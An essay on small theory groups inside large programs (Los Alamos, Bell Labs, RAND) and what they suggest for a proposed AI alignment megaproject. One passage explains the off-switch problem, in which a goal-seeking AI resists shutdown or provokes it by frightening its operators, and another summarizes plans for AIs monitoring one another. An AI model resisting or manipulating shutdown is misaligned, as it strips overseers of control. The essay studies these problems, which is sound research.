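# Small theory groups inside large scientific and military programs

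## Four theory groups and the proposed alignment program

A *theory group* is a small unit that produces concepts, proofs, models and calculations rather than devices or data. Most theorists work in universities, but large organizations have at times kept a few dozen of them among thousands of engineers, soldiers or technicians. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had a theory group at its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, had one for mathematics and later another for theoretical physics. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, had a division of mathematicians. Some people now want a comparable government program to make advanced AI safe, and its leaders would have to decide what role to give theorists.

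A theory group's *parent program* is the large organization or project that houses or pays for it. The *sponsor* is whoever supplies the money and can withdraw it, such as an army, an air force, a telephone company or a donor.

A theory group can save its parent program from building the wrong thing. An early plan for a plutonium bomb at Los Alamos used a gun to fire one piece of the metal into another. Theorists had worked out how fast the pieces must come together to keep a stray neutron from starting the reaction early and spoiling the explosion. In 1944 experimenters found that plutonium made in a reactor gives off so many neutrons by itself that no practical gun could be fast enough, and the laboratory dropped the design that July. Theorists had also shown the experimenters that measuring this neutron rate was urgent, because a calculation depended on it.

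Less often, a theorist finds the general form of a problem that engineers have been solving case by case. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs did this in 1948 by proving that every communication channel, whether a telegraph wire or a noisy radio link, has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as the user likes. Engineers can compare a code's performance with this limit to see how much a better code could still gain.

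A parent program nearly always has more urgent work for clever people than theory. *Protection* means any rule, contract or custom that stops the program from taking a theory group's time, people or freedom to choose problems.

### The four cases

The fourth case, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, was not part of a larger program. Its founders endowed it so that scholars could work on whatever they liked. We include it as a comparison because it shows what theorists do when they have no parent program to serve. But it did later house a computer project that John von Neumann's team began in 1946 and the military helped pay for. Staff numbers in the table are approximate.

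| Theory group | Founded | Sponsor | Size of parent organization | Size of theory group | Who chose the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical Division, Los Alamos | 1943 | US Army | More than 2,000 at the laboratory by 1945; about 125,000 in the whole Manhattan Project at its peak | A few dozen physicists, plus staff who did the computing | The laboratory's leaders, according to what the bomb required |
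| Mathematics and theoretical physics departments, Bell Labs | Bell Labs in 1925; mathematics group in the 1920s, physics department in the 1950s | AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric | About 3,600 in 1925; more than 10,000 by the 1960s | About a dozen at first, several dozen later | Engineers who brought questions, and the theorists themselves |
| Mathematics division, RAND | Project RAND in 1945; independent corporation in 1948 | US Army Air Forces, then the US Air Force | About 200 in early 1948, several hundred a few years later | A few dozen, plus visiting consultants | Mostly the researchers, within a wide subject that the Air Force set |
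| Institute for Advanced Study | 1930 | Louis Bamberger, who had founded a department store in Newark and sold it in 1929, and Bamberger's sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld | No parent program | Six professors in mathematics and physics by 1935, plus visiting members | Each scholar |

RAND fits the pattern least well of the three working groups. It was a small research organization, and the thousands of soldiers and technicians belonged to the Air Force, a separate organization that funded it.

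Three more terms come from Los Alamos and RAND. Los Alamos had *attached theorists*, who had a standing duty to follow a particular experiment or engineering team. The Army wanted the Manhattan Project to use *compartmentalization*, a security rule under which each person learns only what their own task requires. This rule makes theorists' work harder because they have to connect one part of a problem with another. RAND had a *broad contract*, an agreement that pays for research on a wide subject and lets the researchers choose the questions.

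### Alignment, with and without experiments

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The need to cover these more capable systems separates alignment from ordinary quality control. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable and autonomous ones, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute announces grants from a £27 million fund.

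Much alignment research consists of training and testing models. The economist Samuel Hammond describes an example in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4, then their strongest model, to explain what each neuron does in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Of 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 got explanations that accounted for at least 80% of their behavior. This is interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, and it produces data.

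*Conceptual alignment work* is the part of the field that looks for the right definitions, arguments and theorems. One example is the problem of designing a system that lets people switch it off. A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it after a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent one, whatever the goal is. Its designers could add a reward for shutting down, but if the reward is too small, the system still resists, and if it is too large, the system has a reason to provoke a shutdown, perhaps by frightening its operators. The question is whether there is an objective that avoids both problems and that the system would pass on to any successor it builds. Researchers can see this difficulty without training a model, and tests on a model too weak to resist could miss it.

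*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues from the nature of goal-directed systems that AI far beyond human ability would very likely pursue the wrong goals, with lethal results. A program that accepted this argument would spend its money very differently from one that rejected it, so the proposed program needs people who can find the weak step, if there is one.

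Such people need little equipment. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant to the British fund, mentions conceptual approaches as work researchers can do outside the leading AI companies. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan of July 2026, went further and called computing resources "basically useless" for the work of MIRI and of the independent theorists John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. That is one reader's opinion, and AI systems that can do theory weaken it, since they run on computing resources. But it is roughly right for human theorists, whose work is limited mainly by their time and their freedom to use it.

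### Proposals for an alignment megaproject

An *alignment megaproject* is a proposed government program on alignment with the budget and staff of a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program. Estimates of that budget differ considerably. Hammond adjusts only for prices and puts the whole Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's dollars. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, instead take each program's share of the American economy in its peak year and apply it to today's much larger economy. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year now, and NASA's share during Apollo was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year.

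Many discussions of a Manhattan Project for AI have nothing to do with alignment. Berg and Ho estimate how large a model such a project could train. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged Congress to fund a crash program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Genesis Mission, a US program that began with an executive order in November 2025, applies AI to science. Scientific American quotes the order as describing the race for AI dominance as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion to the program, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The comparison has critics, including Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project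 Mindset*, but it has become a way to get large budgets approved.

Hammond's May 2023 proposal is about safety. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee a joint venture of the leading AI companies and compel them to cooperate on alignment research. The government would build high-security data centers with no connection to outside networks, and companies would have to train their riskiest models there. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study their inner workings, and agencies would get a platform for training models for their own use. Hammond expected several billion dollars to buy models well beyond what companies could afford to build. That expectation is now out of date. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that the AI training hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion.

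Theorists have no unit of their own in this plan. Hammond wants existing alignment organizations to have a strong say in research priorities, or even to run the project, and describes most of the data centers as a "jobs program" for interpretability research. The underlying assumption is that understanding will come from experiments on larger models. Hammond argues that if alignment proves as hard as the pessimists think, the project will produce solid evidence for stopping. That may be true, but someone has to say in advance what such evidence would look like, and the off-switch example suggests that this is partly a theorist's job.

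*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) describes, but does not recommend, a scenario in which AI scientists and governments realize late that AGI is months or years away and likely to be catastrophic. They start a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists and many assistants. Van Merwijk writes that on its first day, such a project would need a shared understanding of the problem and a rough roadmap, in the form of a small set of concepts and theories that a large staff could develop quickly. Neither existed in 2022. Van Merwijk doubted that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top scientists could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual progress may not speed up much with more staff.

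A reader's comment under the post explains why the bomb was different. According to the comment, two numbers were unknown at the start, the critical mass of uranium-235 (how much of it sustains a chain reaction) and the rate at which factories could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the first by the second gave the time needed to make a bomb. The theory was solid enough that the Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. The commenter admits to simplifying, but van Merwijk agreed with the main point, that bomb theory in 1942 was far ahead of alignment theory in 2022.

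Hammond hopes the project will produce theory, while van Merwijk requires it before the project starts. Neither describes a protected group of theorists working inside the program while it runs, like the one at Los Alamos.

Two other proposals come a little closer. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* calls for an institute of hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, with computing resources to rival the companies' and small specialized teams to pursue new ideas. Some of those teams could be theory groups, though the proposal doesn't reserve a place for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would enlarge an existing office of the US Department of Commerce to 80–150 technical staff, at $67–155 million a year, which is much smaller than a megaproject. One of its directorates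 would do research, including alignment research, but the staffing plan does not separate theory from model testing.

In the most detailed plan of 2026, AIs do much of the work. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends Plan A, an international arrangement to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, until 2040. In the scenario on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Plan A is more a treaty than a project, but the delay is meant to give alignment research time. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the strategy starts with strong controls, with AIs monitoring one another. Researchers then use interpretability and better training to produce AIs that are honest, cooperative and as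 capable as top human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research, perhaps much faster than people can, and work toward systems that are easier to understand or provably safe. If they fail, the delay can continue indefinitely.

No human theory group appears among those stages. An obvious worry is that somebody must judge whether the AIs' conceptual work is any good. One of the plan's writers, replying to a critic in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. According to the reply, the hope is that many people will have years of access to roughly human-level AIs and make progress in that time.

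Those years may not be available. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) wants a fallback if there is no global pause. The leading companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they have for alignment research. The essay's examples are leads of two months and six months. A theory group that already existed might be very useful in that time, but one founded then would be of little use.

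### The choices in order

Whoever sets up a theory group must first decide its size, which also settles how independent it will be. Van Merwijk's imagined team of 40 is about as large as the historical groups, but a government with $100 billion to spend will feel pressure to hire more people.

The next decision is how to attach theorists to the program. They can follow particular experiments, as at Los Alamos, or wait for engineers to consult them, as at Bell Labs. In an alignment program, the engineers would be the people who train and test models. Where theorists get their problems is a separate decision, because a theorist may work next door to an engineering team and still be free to ignore its questions.

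Annual budgets, broad contracts and endowments also differ greatly in the opportunities they give a sponsor to interfere and to stop funding work that has made no progress.

Review comes last and may be the hardest. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress's auditors assess its national center after three years, and that a separate study examine the center's scientific rigor. Auditors can count completed tests of models, but it is much less clear what they should count for a group that has spent the three years on a definition, or for one whose AI agents have produced ten thousand pages of theory that no person has read.

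## How large and how independent a theory group should be

Whether a program should hire 40 theorists or 400 depends first on whether the larger group would reach an answer sooner. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that in AI alignment it mostly would not. Soares says researchers "stack" if four times as many skilled people can finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Alignment researchers don't seem to stack, because each strong newcomer starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. Soares's examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, another theory organization. Soares argues that their research doesn't help each other's, and that adding a third researcher, John Wentworth, doesn't speed up either of them.

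Soares doesn't blame the researchers, because the space of possible approaches is very large, people need an intuition to guide them through it, and two people with promising intuitions rarely have the same one. Soares guessed that a leading researcher with a few like-minded partners and good support staff might work about twice as fast. But Soares had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and none had worked. In a deliberately crude model of the consequence, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so the answer arrives 30 years after the first researcher starts, however many others join later.

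The fixed 30 years is the weakest part of this model, and several of Soares's readers attacked it. Suppose instead that each direction takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of succeeding each year however long it has already run. Then the first of n independent directions succeeds after 30/n years on average, as if everyone had stacked perfectly on one project. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions. If each direction needs 10 years plus a random period averaging 20, a single direction takes 30 years on average and the first of four takes 15, but no number of directions brings the average below 10.

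Pursuing more directions also raises the chance that at least one is right. If each has a 5% chance and the chances are independent, 10 directions give a 40% chance of at least one success and 20 give 64%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because theorists who trained together and share a mistaken premise will all fail.

Other replies accept that alignment researchers' efforts don't combine, but attribute this to the field's habits. Much alignment theory has appeared on internet forums, where readers reward new frameworks, while academic referees make authors build on earlier work. Good theorists are also often poor managers, so a few failed attempts to unite them prove little. And a failed direction still helps the next person start closer to the answer, provided someone has written down why it failed. A theory group, unlike a scattered field, can require its members to write this down.

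Some people in the field worry, conversely, that growth reduces the number of research directions. In their view, newcomers without their own ideas join an existing agenda, experienced researchers spend their time bringing them up to date, and a large community discourages unusual, risky work. If they are right, hiring 400 theorists could produce fewer directions than hiring 40.

### Two calculations

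Communication among all members takes more of each person's time as a group grows. Each person in a group of n has n−1 colleagues, so the group contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, counting each pair once. Eight people make 28 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. If every pair talked for half an hour a week, each person would spend three and a half hours talking in the group of eight and 49 and a half hours in the group of 100, which is longer than most working weeks.

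Engineers divide a project into parts so that most pairs of people never need to talk. Theorists can do the same once they agree on what the parts are, but in conceptual alignment work, finding the parts is much of the problem.

The second calculation estimates how much faster a group works as it grows when some of its work must be done in order. Suppose a group must do a share s of the work in order, because each step needs the result of the one before, and can divide the rest freely. If one person takes time 1, n people take s + (1−s)/n, so they work 1/(s + (1−s)/n) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With s = 0.5, four people work 1.6 times as fast as one, and no group, however large, works more than twice as fast.

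| People | Pairs | Weekly hours of talk per person, at half an hour per pair | Speed-up if s = 0.1 | Speed-up if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 8.2 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

Soares's guess that helpers can roughly double a leader's speed matches s = 0.5, where s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. The model with a 10-year minimum has the same form with s = 1/3, so it allows at most a threefold speed-up. Nobody has measured s for conceptual alignment work, and it may differ a lot between research directions. But even at a very optimistic s = 0.1, going from 40 people to 100 adds only about an eighth to the speed, and the formula leaves out the extra time a larger group spends communicating. Using large numbers of AI agents for theory would raise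 n, the number of workers, but only agents that also think faster than people would shorten the sequential part.

### Small teams, large teams and a disputed index

Statistics on published science can't supply a value for s. They can show whether small and large teams produce different kinds of work. Wu, Wang and Evans's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Its central measure is the disruption index. For any paper, take all the later papers that cite it or cite something in its reference list. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. The index is

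D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

A score near +1 means that later authors cite the paper without citing the work it built on, so the paper is said to *disrupt*. A score near −1 means that they nearly always cite both, so it is said to *develop* existing work. A paper that develops existing work can still be important. A 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate (an extremely cold gas whose atoms share one quantum state) from sodium scores −0.55, because a rival group had just made one from rubidium, but it still earned a share of a Nobel Prize.

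*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the study, found that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Part of this difference reflects the kind of science that small teams choose, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for subject matter. Larger teams drew on unusual combinations of journals more often, up to eight or ten members. Beyond that size, the advantage shrank and then reversed.

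Critics have since found faults in the index. A paper with no recorded references can only score +1, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had lost. They were disputing a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive since the middle of the last century. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, *Nature* published a version of the critique in August 2026. According to the business school INSEAD, the original researchers replied the same day that the decline remains large under their critics' own model.

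Missing references probably don't explain the result on team size. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, left out every paper with fewer than five references, and the index still fell as teams grew.

Long reference lists are a more serious problem. The more works a paper cites, the more later papers will cite at least one of them, which raises R and pushes D toward zero. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Larger teams also cite more works. When Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this across 7.8 million articles, disruption rose slightly with team size, but the gap between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, too small for a manager to notice.

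Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, objected that Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years, while small teams often wait a decade or more for recognition. They reran the same regressions, which already control for the length of reference lists. With five years of citations, they found the same positive effect of team size as Petersen's group, but with more than ten years, the negative effect returned.

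Huang and Xie then tried another correction, on 47.1 million papers. They deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until the lists were as short as those of single authors, and recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years, thirty years or without limit. They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure also ranks a random Nobel-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors causes disruption.

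Their averaging also has a fault, which Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) showed within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a certain article, and one of its references has only 100 citations. At most 100 papers can cite both, so the article scores at least 0.8 against that reference, however it relates to its important predecessors. Most reference lists contain many such minor works, and their high scores dominate the average. The sodium paper's score rises from −0.55 on the old index to +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classes as developing, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

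Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references, at 20, 30 and 40. Papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% that most strongly develop existing work, especially when the team had ten or more members. This is good evidence for the 2019 title's claim that large teams develop, but not for its claim that small teams disrupt, because a team can develop existing work less without disrupting it more. Whether small teams disrupt more is still open, since two reasonable ways of correcting for reference lists give opposite answers.

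Theorists are a tiny part of these samples, although the 2019 study included a separate check on 1,502 theoretical articles, which Lin and colleagues list among the tests its result passed. The larger problem is that "team size" in all this work means the number of authors on one paper. A division of 40 theorists who write in twos and threes counts as many small teams, so these studies can help show how a theory group should divide itself but say very little about how many people it should employ.

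### Hierarchy and autonomy

Two teams of equal size can differ in how many members do the thinking. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 author statements of who did what on a paper. They counted someone as a leader for tasks such as conceiving, designing or writing up the research, and as support for tasks such as collecting data. The share of leaders ranges from nearly zero in a "tall" team to one in a completely flat team. They trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Its estimates correlated with the reported shares at 0.66, which is reasonably good but leaves considerable error.

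Xu and colleagues found that flat teams more often combined topics that rarely appear together, and that their work got more citations after 20 years. Tall teams got more citations in the first ten years and had more productive leaders. These differences remained when the study compared the same person's work in flatter and taller teams of the same size. One of the outcome measures is the disputed disruption index, but the novelty measure doesn't depend on it. Xu and colleagues say the direction of cause is unclear, and a project that needs a new idea may attract a flat team.

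In the regressions in *Do more heads imply better performance* (2026), by contrast, teams with a higher share of "thought leaders" scored lower on disruptiveness, even after allowing for team size. Different definitions of a leader may explain some of the conflict. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Large*, describe a broad definition like Xu's and a much stricter one that counts only people who conceived and designed the experiments. A team that is flat under the broad definition could be tall under the strict one. This matters less for a theory group, because few of its members only collect data. The practical question is whether junior theorists work on their own ideas or on the director's.

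*Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (Heinze, Shapira and colleagues, 2009) examined 20 highly creative achievements in nanotechnology and human genetics in Europe and the United States. The groups behind them tended to be small, with stable sponsors and quick access to skills outside the group. Heinze and colleagues saw the shift from flexible institutional funding to competitive grants as a threat. Because all 20 cases were successes, the study cannot show how many small, well-supported groups achieved nothing.

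Wu's team found a hint of the same threat in a much larger sample. Among articles from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams developed existing work as much as large ones did. Wu's team suggests that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may expect them to, or that a small team may lock itself into the plan it proposed. If any of these is right, a program that makes its small theory group apply for money project by project loses much of the benefit of keeping it small.

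Complete freedom doesn't seem best either. For *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews surveyed about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 American laboratories and compared their working conditions with their output and with colleagues' judgments of their work. The most effective scientists followed their own ideas but also let several other people influence their goals. The survey is 60 years old, and it can't show whether outside influence improved the work or whether good scientists attract more interested colleagues. Still, it is the only one of these studies that measured autonomy directly. Its finding is plausible for alignment, because a theorist who never talks to people training models may solve a problem that no real system has.

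### A defensible range

A theory group of 12 to 40 people, working in teams of one to five that they form themselves, fits this evidence. Twelve people working in pairs can follow six directions. In a smaller group, one resignation can end a large part of the program. The historical groups had a few dozen theorists. Forty people make 780 pairs, but they can still know roughly what everyone else is doing. A sponsor with money for 100 theorists would do better to start a second group elsewhere, with its own director and a different view of the problem. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, gave similar advice in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, telling funders to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

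Recruitment also limits a group's size. The forum post *PSA* names only a handful of organizations and scattered individuals who work directly on aligning superintelligent AI. A commenter who also counted experiments on current models estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. A theory group of 100 would have to hire mostly from other fields and train people on the job.

The evidence counts against both close control by a sponsor and complete independence. A sponsor who assigns or funds problems one at a time gives up the main reason for having theorists. A group that answers to no one else loses the outside influence that Pelz and Andrews found in the careers of effective scientists. Theorists should have the final say on most of their problems, but at least two outside parties, such as an engineering team and a rival group of theorists, should have a regular chance to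 argue with them. No study establishes what share of theorists' time should go to the program's own questions.

The size range is less well supported than it looks. Its upper limit comes from arithmetic and precedent, its lower limit comes from common sense, and no one has compared theory groups of different sizes on the same problem. None of these studies rules out a group of 8 or 60. Since hiring a theorist is much easier than dismissing one, it makes sense to start near the bottom of the range and add people only when they would work in a direction that the group lacks.

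## Los Alamos: theorists attached to experiments

The designers of the first atomic bombs couldn't learn from small-scale tests, as most engineering projects can. Smyth points out in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's public account of the work, that too small an amount of material does not explode at all. Uranium-235 and plutonium were also nearly unobtainable during the design work. Los Alamos therefore needed theorists to predict what it couldn't test, and they had to stay close to the experiments that supplied their numbers.

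The physicist Hans Bethe led the laboratory's Theoretical Division during the war. The fullest account of the division is in the official record, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume in 1946, had been one of the laboratory's administrators, so his account is well informed but unlikely to criticize the management harshly.

### A small division with a voice at the top

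Bethe (2008) says in *Becoming director of the Los Alamos Theoretical Division*, an interview recorded in 1996, that the division had 20 or 30 members at first and about a hundred at the end. The initial group was a large share of the laboratory, whose planners expected to employ about a hundred scientists. By May 1945 the laboratory had 2,231 people, and a hundred theorists would have been about 4.5% of them. The personnel graphs in Hawkins and colleagues fit this estimate. After August 1944 the engineering divisions grew until they and the machine shops had more than half of the staff, while the Theoretical Division stayed small.

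*Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, which Bethe wrote in 1954 (Bethe, 1982), gives a lower figure of "over thirty scientists" before the postwar departures. The higher figure probably includes the people who ran the calculating machines. If so, theorists made up less than 2% of the laboratory.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, got the idea of divisions from Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, two physicists at MIT's wartime radar laboratory. They warned that nobody could personally direct 20 independent groups and recommended copying the radar laboratory's structure, in which each division had about five to ten groups, with five to ten scientists in each group. They also recommended Bethe to lead the theorists.

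Bethe's division was organized informally until implosion, the alternative to the gun design, became important. It had five groups from March 1944 and eight by August 1945.

| Group | Main subject | Leader in March 1944 | Leader in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Implosion, and at first the hydrogen bomb | Edward Teller | Rudolf Peierls |
| T-2 | How neutrons spread through material | Robert Serber | Robert Serber |
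| T-3 | Efficiency of the bomb | Victor Weisskopf | Victor Weisskopf |
| T-4 | Further problems on the spread of neutrons | Richard Feynman | Richard Feynman |
| T-5 | Computing | Donald Flanders | Donald Flanders |
| T-6 | Computing with IBM punched-card machines | – | Eldred Nelson |
| T-7 | Damage from the explosion | – | Joseph Hirschfelder |
| T-8 | Possible later designs | – | George Placzek |

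T-7 had been a theory group in the Ordnance Division, which designed the bomb's hardware. It moved to the Theoretical Division when it had nearly finished its ordnance work. T-5 did calculations for the other groups. Hawkins and colleagues almost apologize for writing so little about it, because the rest of the division could not have worked without it.

Bethe also sat on the Governing Board, which made policy for the whole laboratory and at first had seven members. The board heard the latest calculations and measurements and used them to set requirements for the engineers and chemists. Theoretical results therefore reached the people who had to act on them without passing through managers who might not follow the argument.

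Bethe's seat on the board took up a good deal of his time. For the first eight months the board spent about two thirds of its meetings on housing, transport, salaries and similar matters, and it once ruled on a request for a single pickup truck. In July 1944 Oppenheimer divided its work between an administrative board and a technical one, and Bethe joined both. The other theorists avoided most of this administrative work. They needed few buildings and little equipment, and in the last year of the war they could work "rather unobtrusively", as Hawkins and colleagues put it, while other divisions struggled with construction and purchasing.

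### A named theorist for each experiment

Within weeks of the laboratory's opening, Bethe wrote a one-page memo, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Theoretical Group Organization* (1943), that made particular theorists responsible for particular experiments. It probably dates from May 6, 1943. The date stamp on the surviving copy is blurred, but Bethe refers to a meeting on April 30 and describes the experiments as still being planned.

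The theorists on the list had to keep informed about their experiments, whether or not anyone asked them a question. An experimenter who wanted help was to go first to the assigned theorist, who would bring in others if necessary. Bethe expected to change the list as the laboratory planned new experiments and hired new theorists.

Robert Christy and Stanley Frankel were assigned to the neutron-scattering experiments. Feynman was the only theorist assigned to one set of measurements, and he shared responsibility for instruments with Emil Konopinski. Teller and Nicholas Metropolis were assigned to chemistry and metallurgy. Bethe, who headed the division, also took assignments.

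Attaching theorists to experiments deals with two common problems. Experimenters often don't know which theorist understands their difficulty, and at Los Alamos they only needed to know the one attached to their experiment. Theorists often hear about an experiment after the equipment exists and it is too late to change the design. The attached theorists were supposed to hear about it earlier. They also stayed in Bethe's division, which gave them some protection from experimental groups that wanted full-time assistants.

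The practice lasted, and every experimental group eventually had theorists assigned to it. Before an experiment, the theorists calculated whether the proposed design could give an answer accurate enough to justify the work. Afterwards, they helped interpret the data. This was essential when an instrument recorded the combined effect of many nuclear events, because the experimenters needed a theory to get from the reading to the quantity they wanted. Theorists also analyzed how well detectors worked, and some proposed experiments. Feynman suggested one that nobody performed as described, although several later experiments used its principle.

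In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, and the theorists came to regard themselves as a service division for that program. They drew up a plan that assigned whole theory groups to experimental groups. The theorists attended the experimenters' meetings and advised them on request. Hawkins and colleagues considered this the laboratory's most thoroughly organized service arrangement.

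Experiments also exposed mistakes in the theory. One series of measurements differed from the theorists' predictions by about 50%. The theorists traced part of the gap to inaccurate data in their calculations, and better data reduced it, though some doubt about the method remained. In the last months before the first bomb test, Peierls's group worked mainly on disagreements between experiments and its most detailed calculations. After checking both for errors, the group revised its predictions downward.

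Theorists can earn their colleagues' trust by making predictions those colleagues can check, as they did at Los Alamos with the Water Boiler, a small reactor that used uranium dissolved in water. They estimated by several methods how much uranium it would need, partly to see how far the methods disagreed. Their final figure was almost exactly right when the reactor started in May 1944. They admitted that this was lucky, since some of their assumptions had been guesses, but other people at the laboratory respected them more for it.

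The record can't show how much time the laboratory saved by attaching theorists to experiments, because there was no second laboratory without them for comparison. Consulting took up a considerable part of the division's time until the end of the war, and much of it was routine calculation. Bethe's theorists accepted this because they agreed on the goal and expected the job to end. They had little freedom to choose their problems but a good deal in how to solve them.

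Much of their own work was removing simplifications one at a time. In their first calculations of how neutrons spread, they assumed that all neutrons travel at the same speed and scatter equally in every direction, along with other things they knew to be false. They listed these assumptions, and over the next year or so they found ways to do without some and showed by trial calculations that others made little difference to the results. An outsider could have used the list to judge their progress, which is not possible with most theoretical work.

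### Free talk inside the fence

The Army normally protected secrets by compartmentalization. Many of the scientists had worked under that rule on other war projects, and they strongly opposed it. They argued that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve problems nobody could foresee, so nobody could decide in advance who needed to know what.

As a compromise, scientists could talk freely within the laboratory but accepted stricter isolation from everyone else. This was a decisive reason for putting the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico. The Army fenced and guarded the whole town and put a second fence around the laboratory buildings, and censors read the mail.

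Oppenheimer, rather than an Army officer, ran security policy, with a military intelligence officer as an adviser. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the military would not control what scientists told one another. But Oppenheimer answered to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, so the guarantee depended on Groves's willingness to respect it.

Groves at first wanted the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer agreed. Seidel writes in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* that Bacher and Rabi were horrified when they learned of this in January 1943. They argued that in any dispute, the whole laboratory would have to obey its military superiors and would lose its scientific independence. Groves gave way because Oppenheimer could not recruit on those terms. The laboratory would be civilian until at least January 1944, and Groves never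 raised the question again. Bacher took a post there and handed in a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Even with the better terms, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer tried to recruit came.

Free exchange mattered most at the weekly Colloquium. Any staff member could attend, and those who went regularly would know fairly completely what the laboratory was trying to do and how well it was doing. Reports and smaller seminars carried most of the technical information, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that the Colloquium was the laboratory's hardest meeting to justify on narrow technical grounds. They also concede that it seemed to be the greatest danger to secrecy. They defend it mainly because it maintained a sense of common effort and responsibility.

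This defense is plausible but hard to test. Speakers did make concessions to security, avoiding matters of little scientific interest and great military value and sometimes leaving out numbers. "Staff" also meant only people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, so a technician or machine operator might be inside both fences and still know almost nothing.

Talking to other parts of the Manhattan Project was much harder. According to Seidel, Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, left in the spring of 1943 to protest Groves's compartmentalization. Hawkins and colleagues mention only that Condon had never fully decided to stay.

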